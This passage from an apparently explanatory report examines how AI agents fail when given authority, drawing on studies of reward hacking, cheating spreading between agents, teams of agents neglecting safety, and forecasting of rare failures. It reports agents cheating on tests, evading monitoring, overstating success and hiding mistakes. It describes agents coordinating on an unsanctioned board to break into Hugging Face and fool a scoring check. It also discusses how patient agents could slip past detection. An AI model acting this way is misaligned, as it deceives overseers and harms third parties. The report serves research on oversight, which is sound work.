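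None of these studies shows an agent making a long-term plan to gain power. An agent that cheats to finish a task gains something immediately, whereas the argument about misaligned agents requires one that gives up immediate gains in the hope of larger ones later and keeps the same aim from one job to the next. The British institute cautions that cheating doesn't imply anything like a human intention to deceive. The evidence is strongest for the first two premises, that models can pursue unintended goals and can recognise tests. It is much weaker for the claim that a model would behave well for months to obtain more authority.

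### Whether weaker systems would give a warning

The main reply to the argument is that people would have warning of the problem. Less capable or less careful agents should try to hide a harmful aim and fail before any agent is clever enough to succeed. People could study those failures and fix the cause before granting authority.

Visible failures are common. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model rated 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people don't post about every failure. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked at 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% and severe cases of overstating success in about 2%,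 though some sessions may have had both. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (August 2026) reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation.

Warnings of this kind should keep coming if agents are bad at judging when they will be caught. Suppose people catch each harmful attempt with probability c, independently of the others. On average they will then see

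c / (1 − c)

failed attempts before the first one that succeeds. If they catch 90%, that is nine warnings, and the chance of no warning at all is only 10%. But an agent that waits until the chance of being caught has dropped to 10% will succeed on its first attempt nine times out of ten. The reply is therefore strong against careless agents and weak against patient ones, which are the agents that the argument is about.

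A mix of careless and patient agents helps, because a careless one can reveal an aim that a patient one shares. The wide range of cheating rates suggests that such a mix exists today. The mix helps less if the aim appears only in more capable systems. Someone who had examined only the early version of o3 in the promise test would have seen a modest effect and could easily have missed how large it would become. Companies also need time to act on a warning. If agents go from clumsy to competent within a few months, companies may still be investigating the clumsy agents' failures when the competent agents arrive.

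The first serious attempts may also happen where outsiders can't see them. Pistillo and colleagues expect the most capable systems to work inside AI companies before anyone else can use them, and those companies are already handing over research decisions to AI agents. They report that in 2026 agents used inside AI companies tried to hack government websites and other firms. These incidents became public, which supports the reply. But the agents involved were leading companies' own systems, so less capable agents elsewhere won't necessarily fail first.

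Even a visible failure may not change what people do. Companies can treat it as an ordinary bug, especially if nearly all the other failures were. They may also fix the behaviour they caught without fixing its cause. Højmark and colleagues point out that training against bad behaviour might only teach a model what graders reward in that setting. Later tests would then look better although the model's aims hadn't changed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's concern that as models improve, their cheating may become harder to detect and more harmful when it works, even if they cheat no more often. Small, visible failures could then continue at a steady rate while a growing share of all failures were serious and undetected.

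A failure can also be widely publicised months before it enters systematic records. Yue's posts spread widely in February, but the AI Incident Database didn't add the case until June. By then, her agent had apologised, saved a rule to get explicit approval in future, and told her it wouldn't happen again. That rule was also a text instruction, and it didn't change the agent's access to her email.

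## How failures trigger one another and strike many users at once

An agent that misreads a stock count may order forty valves the factory doesn't need, then cancel an order for gaskets to stay within its budget. Both failures come from the same misreading, so treating them as independent would misjudge the risk. Misbehaviour can also spread from one agent to another, and many companies can fail together because they use the same model. In each case, there may be a very bad week even if the average number of failures looks harmless.

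### Errors that lead to more errors

The Hawkes model, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, describes events that make further events more likely. Seismologists use versions of it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. For an agent, the rate of incidents at time t is

μ + the sum of φ(t − tᵢ) over all past incidents.

Here μ is the baseline rate, tᵢ is the time of incident i, and φ is the fading extra risk that an incident leaves behind. An hour after misreading the stock count, the agent may still be planning around the wrong number, but by the next week someone has probably corrected it.

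Let b be the average number of further incidents that each incident directly triggers. Each of those triggers b more on average, so a cluster that starts with one incident has an expected size of

1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b), as long as b is below 1.

The expected cluster size is 2 incidents at b = 0.5 and 10 at b = 0.9. If b is 1 or more, the expected size is infinite, so in practice the cluster may continue until someone shuts the agent down.

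An average of ten incidents per cluster can be hard to notice because, in the standard version of the model, more than half of all clusters at b = 0.9 contain only one or two incidents, and a few very large ones raise the average. A company that had seen five small clusters could easily conclude that its agent's errors rarely trigger further incidents. By the same formula, supervision that lowers b from 0.9 to 0.5 removes 80% of incidents, even if it prevents none of the original ones.

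Yan and colleagues looked for this pattern in records of agents at work. They examined 163 coding sessions from five software projects, which contained 161 incidents, and 950 benchmark runs, in which 270 of 9,017 scored decisions failed. In one coding session, the agent tried to open a file in the wrong place after it had already found the right place. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had read the code that contained the step.

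For each dataset, they fitted two models that were identical except that only one could use the agent's past incidents. They then compared how well the two models predicted data not used for fitting.

| Data | What the models predicted | Gain from using past incidents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding sessions | When an incident happens | 10.0 | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| Coding sessions | When it happens and which type it is | 15.3 | 6.1 to 25.2 |
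| Benchmark runs | Whether a decision fails (gain per 1,000 decisions) | 4.2 | 1.9 to 7.0 |

The gains are differences in log-likelihood, which measures how probable the actual events were under a model. For the 52 incidents in the held-back coding sessions, a gain of 10 means that each incident was, on average, about 21% more probable under the better model.

The evidence for clustering is weaker than the table suggests. Only 8 of the 78 held-back coding sessions had more than one incident. An earlier, smaller test set gave smaller gains, with 95% intervals that included zero. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because they had already examined the data and tried other versions of the model.

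Early mistakes can also predict later ones without causing them, because an agent will make several mistakes on an unusually hard task even if none of them leads to another. The models allow for differences between projects, but not for every difference in difficulty. This matters because correcting the first error prevents later ones only if the first error causes them.

Experiments that insert errors are better evidence of causation. Yan and colleagues cite one in which adding mistaken steps to a model's context made its later steps less accurate, even in larger models. Versions that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, so b may be lower for agents built on such models. Nobody has measured b for a purchasing agent, and the values of 0.5 and 0.9 are only illustrations.

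### When to take control back

If incidents trigger one another, a recent incident is a reason to supervise more closely for a while. Yan and colleagues model this with two states, one in which a person directs the work with AI help and one in which the agent works alone. Having a person direct the work costs more, but the person can check the agent's work, which makes past incidents less likely to trigger new ones without changing the baseline rate of incidents. A controller decides how urgently to switch between the two states, and each switch has a cost.

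The researchers used a learning algorithm to determine when to switch in a simulated project. The algorithm's score was the project's benefits minus penalties for operation, checking, switching and instability.

| Policy | Score when the AI starts in control | Score when a person starts in control |
|---|---|---|
| AI always in control | −98.1 | |
| Person always in control | | −96.0 |
| Switching, without a memory of when incidents happened | −95.0 | −97.2 |
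| Switching, with that memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Approximate best policy with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

When a person started in control, switching without the memory was worse than never delegating. That policy knew how many incidents there had been but not how recent they were. But the same memory didn't help two other learning algorithms, so the benefit depends partly on the method.

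The best division of labour depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI started in control, the person's share of the time was 1% if past incidents had half the normal effect, 46% at the normal effect and 74% at one and a half times the normal effect. As the fixed cost of human labour rose from 75% to 125% of the normal level, the person's share fell from 76% to 14%, and the average number of incidents rose from 5.1 to 6.2. The researchers built the benefit of checking into the simulation, so these results show how to supervise only if checking works, which the simulation did not test.

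The model assumes that people notice incidents promptly. This assumption matters most after a quiet period, when the memory of past incidents fades and returning control to the agent looks attractive. A period in which the agent hides its mistakes looks just as quiet, so a controller like this might have returned work to the Replit agent. Yan and colleagues suggest that delays in detection could make sustained supervision more valuable, and they treat limits on an agent's access as the first line of defence.

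### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly have agents work in teams and read one another's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on whether cheating spreads this way. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents were told not to write code just to pass the test, and they could report the fault instead. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

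In other experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. The figures below come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the team's record contained | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, with a note that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

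The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected work stayed in the record, and a third of the agents that saw it cheated anyway. A company that catches a bad order should therefore keep it out of the examples that other agents read, although Vaid didn't test whether removing a cheat stops the spread.

The record might encourage cheating by making it look permitted or by showing agents how to do it, and there is evidence for both. With no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the tests, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and no such sentence. But most agents copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected, which is hard to explain by permission alone.

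Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, with each agent seeing the work of six others. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds where honest agents stayed silent. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

A shared record can make even a weak tendency to copy dangerous, because more agents see each cheat. If six agents see each cheat, b reaches 1 when each agent has a one-in-six chance of copying it, ignoring overlaps between neighbours. If 600 agents read the same record, a one-in-600 chance is enough.

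Some results were encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on their next problem (70%, compared with 32%), but the difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Starting new agents may therefore keep cheating from carrying over to later problems.

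Warnings from honest agents also worked if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the study is better evidence of how cheating can spread than of how often it starts.

### Errors that fade between agents

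Factual errors may behave differently from cheating. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers on ten subjects along chains of two or three agents, each of which could revise the earlier agents' work. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for false or unsupported claims, with higher scores being worse. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. But accuracy also fell, from 78.9% to 76.9%, so the agents seem to have removed some correct details along with the errors.

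This is evidence against assuming that errors always compound, but it has a serious weakness because each model seems to have always held the same position in the chain. The last agent's average score in the three-agent chains matches Llama's overall average to six decimal places, and the average for all first agents matches GPT-5.3's. The scores may have fallen because Llama writes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3, rather than because the agents corrected one another. Running the same models in every order would separate these explanations.

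Even so, the contrast with Vaid's results has a plausible explanation. An agent that reads a wrong date has no reason to keep it and may know the right one, but it does have a reason to copy a successful cheat when that is the only way to pass the test. A purchasing team may correct a colleague's wrong part number but copy that colleague's trick for getting around the spending limit.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

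A team of agents can also cause harm without any copying, because each agent does its own part and leaves the overall result to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers all running on the same model.

In one task, teams built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but doing both was impossible. Teams generally chose to save more money and miss more patients.

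| Model | Change in the share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

The most capable model had the largest gap on this task but the smallest on a second one, which was to build a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent, or even of the same team on other work.

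Teams tested the finished sepsis software less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. This explanation fit the news recommender less well. An agent also has good reason to stay within its assigned task, because rewriting its colleagues' work could cause other harm.

Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Their remedy would be easy to try in a purchasing department, where one agent might choose parts, another negotiate prices and a third schedule deliveries, with none of them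 checking whether the factory can keep running.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest documented case of agents misbehaving together happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them got in touch on an unsanctioned message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

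Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for a way to cheat. Within hours of the first message, they had found one that would have worked. But they believed, apparently wrongly, that the test would also check how they had reached their answers, so they spent days looking for ways to fool that check. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring worked. An AI classifier found this motive in 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, and a wish to help other agents in 21.

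The agents divided up the work, and one of them sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. However, one agent refused to take part, and another asked the board before emailing a researcher and dropped the idea when a third agent objected.

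Contagion, like the spread of cheating in Vaid's networks, explains only part of the case. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of one agent's breakthrough, but the agents had a lot in common before they exchanged any messages. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that one internal model was behind most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for roughly 5%. Similar agents facing the same obstacle also found similar solutions separately. Agents had set up another message board about five hours earlier, and the founder of the main one didn't know about it.

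The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, so the counts are approximate. OpenAI also chose which dates they could examine. Still, the case shows why counting agents can mislead. The agents were copies of one model reading the same messages, so 700 of them joining may be closer to one failure repeated 700 times than to 700 people separately making an error of judgement.

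### When one cause hits every firm

Suppose 1,000 firms use purchasing agents, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of a failure that shuts its factory. On average, one factory shuts each year, whether the failures are independent or all come from a single fault in a model that every firm uses. Independent failures would rarely shut more than three factories in a year, while the shared fault would shut all 1,000 at once, about once every 1,000 years.

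| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year without any failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a year | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of ten years without any failure | About 1 in 22,000 | 99% |

In the shared case, all 1,000 firms fail together once every 1,000 years on average, and none fail in the other years. Trout and colleagues' index of incidents per use would probably show no problem until the first joint failure.

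A shared cause also means that firms can't learn much faster by pooling their records. After ten years, the firms would have 10,000 firm-years without a failure, and the rule of three would put the yearly risk below 0.03%, though the true risk is more than three times that. When the same fault would make all the firms fail together, ten years of records amount to only ten trials, which can rule out only a yearly risk above about 26%.

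Real risks usually have both separate and shared causes. Suppose 0.09 of the 0.1 percentage points come from each firm's own circumstances and 0.01 from a fault they share. In nearly every year, the firms would average 0.9 unrelated failures, which nobody could distinguish from an average of 1. A long history of scattered failures therefore doesn't rule out a shared fault that makes the firms fail together.

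If each failure costs $10 million, the average loss is $10 million a year in both columns of the table, and an insurer could cover it by charging each firm $10,000. But in the shared case the insurer would one day owe $10 billion, or a thousand years of premiums. Trout and colleagues consider such losses uninsurable for now and advise insurers to exclude failures of model providers from their policies. This would protect insurers but leave firms without cover for the failure most likely to hit their suppliers and customers at the same time.

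Trout and colleagues also describe how the damage could spread through the economy. In their worst case, a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage causes a slowdown, insurers suddenly withdraw cover, and the total cost reaches several trillion dollars. They compare this to the aftermath of the September 11, 2001 attacks, when terrorism insurance collapsed, construction projects stalled and airlines stopped flying. This is a scenario, not a forecast. In it, frightened insurers and investors spread the damage, even if no AI system triggers a failure in another.

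### How much firms really share

Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so the largest must have more than a quarter of the market. If the 1,000 firms were typical, at least 267 of them would depend on the same provider.

The 267 wouldn't necessarily all fail together, because they may use different versions of the model, different software around it and different limits on what it may do. An outage or a faulty update could reach all of them within hours. A tendency to order the wrong valve in rare circumstances would appear only where those circumstances arose, so the failures might be spread over months. Concentration would then have an advantage, because the provider could learn from the first failure and correct the model for everyone. The share of deployments also doesn't measure how many decisions the agents make or how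 much depends on them.

A firm could protect itself by having a model from another provider check its agent's orders, but this helps less if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model misses one bad order in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same order once in 10,000 bad orders. If the second model misses half of the bad orders that the first one misses, both fail once in 200, which is fifty times as often. Each model's error rate is 1% in both cases, so to tell them apart the firm would have to give both models the same orders and count the errors they share.

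Vaid's experiments partly show how weaknesses overlap across models. An accepted cheat led to more cheating in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models from other developers, but never in Claude Opus 5.5. Using a different provider's model would have helped in that setting. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a firm can't rely on one provider's models to resist copying. These results compare general tendencies, so they don't show whether two models fail on the same individual problems.

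A second copy of the same model can sometimes be a useful check. The AI reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats ran on the same model as the agents that cheated. It could detect cheating when given that task, even though copies of it cheated when they had to pass the test themselves. This is encouraging for checks on rule-breaking but less so for checks on factual mistakes, because a model that wrongly identifies a valve as compatible may make the same mistake when it reviews the order.

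People are less likely to make the same mistakes as a model, but they may not be available when everyone needs them. One manufacturer whose agent fails can hire temporary buyers for a month. If 267 manufacturers lose their agents in the same week, they will compete for the same few buyers, and there will be even fewer if most companies have stopped training them.

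## Forecasting rare failures before they happen

A clean test record provides little evidence about the risk of rare disasters, and waiting for the first one is especially dangerous when hundreds of companies run the same model. Some researchers have therefore tried to get more information from each test than a pass or a fail.

### Measuring how close a model comes to failing

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get a safe reply 9,999 times and a harmful one once. A single test of that request would almost certainly miss the harmful reply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability of a bad reply to each test query. It then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast how high the probability would be for the worst query in a much larger set.

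1. Draw the test queries from the same source as the queries the model will get in use.
2. For each query, estimate p, the probability that the model's reply shows the bad behaviour.
3. Convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Rank the queries by score. Among 1,000 test queries, the highest score stands for the one-in-1,000 query and the tenth highest for the one-in-100 query.
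5. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: ln(share of queries that score above s) = a × s + b, where a is negative.
6. Extend the line to rarer queries. The one-in-n query should score −(ln n + b)/a, and reversing step 3 turns that score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods larger than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues expect these scores to follow the Gumbel pattern, in which the top score rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in queries. The double logarithm also keeps every forecast between 0 and 1.

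Suppose a company tests its purchasing agent on 1,000 order requests and estimates, for each one, the probability p that the agent will buy the wrong valve. One request in 100 has a p of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1 in 10,000. Between these two levels, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. On the fitted line, it falls by a third of its current value with each further factor of ten in rarity.

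| Request | −ln p | Score | Probability of the wrong valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| One in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| One in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

Running the 1,000 test requests once each would almost certainly have produced no wrong valve. But if the line still holds at 100,000 requests, the worst of them has a 1.7% chance of producing one, and the chance of at least one across all 100,000 is about 12%. Scaling up the average probability from the test would put that second figure below 2%, because most of the risk comes from requests too rare to appear in the test.

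### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried the method on requests for help with making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the measured result for two Claude models and their base models.

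Estimating a one-in-a-million probability by sampling would take millions of replies per query. The researchers instead chose one harmful sentence for each substance and calculated how likely the model was to produce exactly that sentence. This takes only a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions.

The table compares the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The last two rows use 1,000 test queries.

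| What they forecast | Average error, line through the ten highest scores | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| How often a query exceeds a set probability | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The bell curve is least accurate in the middle row, where a small error in the tail produces a huge error in the estimated frequency. Most queries are ordinary, so a curve can describe them well and still be wrong about the few that matter.

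Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, some forecasts must have missed by a factor of a thousand or more. Those misses were small in absolute terms, because the chance of any one exact sentence is usually tiny. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for forecasts based on the bell curve. Erring on the high side is safer, but a company using these forecasts would still underestimate its worst query about one time in three.

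In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would produce such a reply more than half the time.

The method also did fairly well on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Developers adapt a model to different jobs with standing instructions, called a system prompt. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 of these and measured how each one changed the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. They were off by 14 points on the questions where no tested prompt had made the bad answer the likelier one, which was only a little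 better than the bell curve's 18. Developers most need forecasts in these cases. A model may also act differently as an agent than its answers to written questions suggest.

No forecast went beyond a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but checking this would be very expensive. If use doubles every three months, it grows a thousandfold in two and a half years, so a company would have to repeat the test as use grew. The researchers similarly suggest continuing to measure the highest probabilities while the model is in use and updating the forecast. This may be the best way to use the method for gradual delegation. A company could forecast only the next tenfold increase in use, make that increase, and then refit the line before deciding on another.

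### Kinds of input that the test left out

The forecast assumes that the test contains the same kinds of query as real use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out what happens when it doesn't. They show that

forecast − actual highest score = noise + curvature − missing kinds,

apart from a remainder that is small for many common shapes of tail.

The noise comes from fitting only ten random points, which tends to make the forecast slightly too high. Apart from its scale, the noise is the same for every model. Curvature, where the true scores bend away from the straight line, can make the forecast too high or too low. The last term appears when a rare, risky kind of query occurs in use but not in the test, and it always makes the forecast too low.

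In the purchasing example, suppose one request in 2,000 is for a discontinued part, and the agent orders the wrong valve for 20% of those requests. A test of 1,000 requests has a 61% chance of including none of them. The company would then fit its line only to ordinary requests and forecast a 12% chance of any wrong valve in 100,000 requests, when the agent would actually order about ten. A better way of fitting the line would not help, because ordinary requests contain no information about how the agent handles discontinued parts.

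This kind of error seems common with prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues underestimated only a third of the time, perhaps because a single model had written all their requests for a given substance, so the requests varied less than what people type.

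A forecast from this method is therefore better evidence of danger than of safety. If the line reaches a worrying probability within the planned number of decisions, the company has good reason to stop and investigate. If the line stays below that level, the reassurance applies only to the kinds of request in the test.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Because the shape of the tail depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small part that represents the test and a large part that represents real use. They fit the line to the small part, measure how far it misses the highest scores in the large part, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

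This can go wrong because a forecast that is too low also becomes accurate if the model gets worse. In one run without protection against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a risk score.

The researchers tested it in two settings. In a password game, a small language model had to keep a secret from users who tried to extract it, and about 0.3% of the prompts were especially effective attacks. In a gridworld, a simple simulated maze, an agent had to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on new tasks. The correction is a simple adjustment to the forecast, learned from the training tasks.

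| Setting | Trained for an accurate forecast | Trained only to lower risk or do the task better |
|---|---|---|
| Password game | About 60 | Under 6 |
| Password game, with correction | About 75 | Under 6 |
| Gridworld | 14 | 15 |
| Gridworld, with correction | 52 | 26 |

These are squared errors, so a 60-fold reduction makes the typical error about eight times smaller, and a 14-fold reduction makes it nearly four times smaller. In the gridworld, ordinary training improved the uncorrected forecast just as much as the new method did, so the new method forecast better there only with the correction. The new method did lower the worst losses more than ordinary training did.

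Results on real prompts were weaker. The first training runs on the toxic prompts ruined the models' replies. Gentler training barely changed the model and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, improving results in 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

Training against a risk score can also teach a model to score well without becoming safer. The password score was based only on the first word of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of three versions of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, and the two trained versions never leaked it.

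The main obstacle for a company would be that training needs many inputs, including the rare, risky kinds, and the researchers tested only kinds of task that had appeared in training. The method could help a company that knows about discontinued parts and has to forecast the risk again for each new factory, but it does not protect against a kind of order that nobody has thought of.

### Looking for failures on purpose

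A company that suspects a particular kind of order is likely to fail can test it far more often than it occurs, then weight the results by how common it is. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If the company writes 500 requests for discontinued parts, it will see about 100 wrong valves, or 20%. Since one request in 2,000 is of this kind, these orders produce about one wrong valve per 10,000 requests overall. Observing 100 such failures in ordinary business would take about a million orders, or ten years at 100,000 a year.

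The estimate is only as good as the company's prior knowledge of which situations cause failures and how common those situations will be. If discontinued parts become ten times as common next year, the estimate will be ten times too low. Jones and colleagues point out that automated searches for bad inputs have a related problem, since they can find failures so rare that nobody would ever run into them and miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

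A related technique, multilevel splitting, suits long tasks better. Testers start many runs, keep those that come closest to failing, and start new runs from those points. If a disaster requires passing through six stages, and one in ten of the runs that reach each stage gets through it, the disaster has a probability of one in a million, but each stage is common enough to measure. This works only if testers can save and restore the full state of the agent and its environment, and can tell which runs are getting closer to failure.

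Schwarzer and Niekum accept that these methods can be accurate but object that they deliberately cause many failures, which may be dangerous even during a test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so this is a practical concern. The objection matters little for an agent that might order the wrong valve, because a test order need not reach a supplier. It matters much more for agents that can break into other computers, and forecasting from near-failures has an advantage in those cases.

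### Failures that no single query reveals

All of these forecasts start from a probability for one input, but it is often unclear what that input would be for an agent that works for hours. Summer Yue's agent probably deleted her emails because a long job had pushed her instruction out of its memory, and no individual email would have had a high risk score. Testers could score whole jobs instead, but a job has no exact sentence whose probability they can calculate. To estimate a one-in-10,000 chance of failure by sampling, they would need about 10,000 runs of the same job to expect one failure.

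A graded outcome would help because it can identify jobs that come close to disaster from only a few runs. In the gridworld, Schwarzer and Niekum also scored each layout by the agent's average result over one to sixteen attempts, and their training still improved the forecast, by factors of 6.5 to 29.7. A purchasing company could record how many days of spare parts remained at the worst point of each simulated month. But someone has to choose that measure, and an agent that damages the factory in a way unrelated to spare parts would still get a good score.

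The fitted line applies to more decisions of the same kind, so it does not cover cases where a company gives its agent authority over a new kind of decision, such as choosing suppliers. The method also assumes that the measured probabilities are accurate. If the model recognised the test and behaved better because of it, the forecast risk would be too low. The method forecasts whether a failure will occur, but not how much damage it would do.

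Methods for forecasting rare failures are least suited to slow social harms. If people gradually lose influence over their institutions, there may be no single reply or action by an AI that anyone could label as the failure. A thousand towns might each delegate their planning decisions to AI agents for good reasons, and every decision might be acceptable. Researchers have no measure of how close this loss of influence is to becoming irreversible, so they have to rely on judgement.

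### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. This one ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed every round.

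For each risk they knew well, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as now, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

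One of the 24 risks is "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes people delegating key decisions to AI systems, and 127 experts listed it among their areas of expertise. It was not one of the five risks with the highest average severity under current practices. Assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, experts on average gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and gave none less than 5%. Loss of agency was not among those five, so the panel's average for it lies between 5% and 10%.

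An average like this can hide disagreement among experts. Ten experts average 7% if they all answer 7%, but also if nine answer 1% and one answers 61%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts mostly agreed on the chance of substantial harm, the middle of the range, but differed sharply on the chance of catastrophe.

Experts who commented on loss of agency understood it differently. One put the chance of catastrophe at 10% under current practices and 5% with mitigations, arguing that cheap precautions seldom address gradual disempowerment. Another worried that millions of interacting agents would become impossible to understand and too important to switch off. A third mostly had in mind suicides among people who depend on AI for emotional support. They also disagreed about who should act. One held users primarily responsible for how they delegate, while another blamed developers because their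 designs determine how much control users keep.

These numbers may be too high. The experts specialise in AI risk, some of them volunteered, and research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but they defined catastrophe far more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths, so the gap in opinion is smaller than it looks.

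The study may also understate the concern about gradual delegation, because a forecast that ends in 2030 would capture little of a harm that builds up over twenty years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their severity scale may be easier to apply to attacks than to gradual social change. The survey also predates the incidents of 2026, so the same experts might answer differently now.

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under current practices. These chances should not be added up, because the risks overlap and share causes. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if the 18 were independent, but they are not, and nobody asked the experts for a combined figure.

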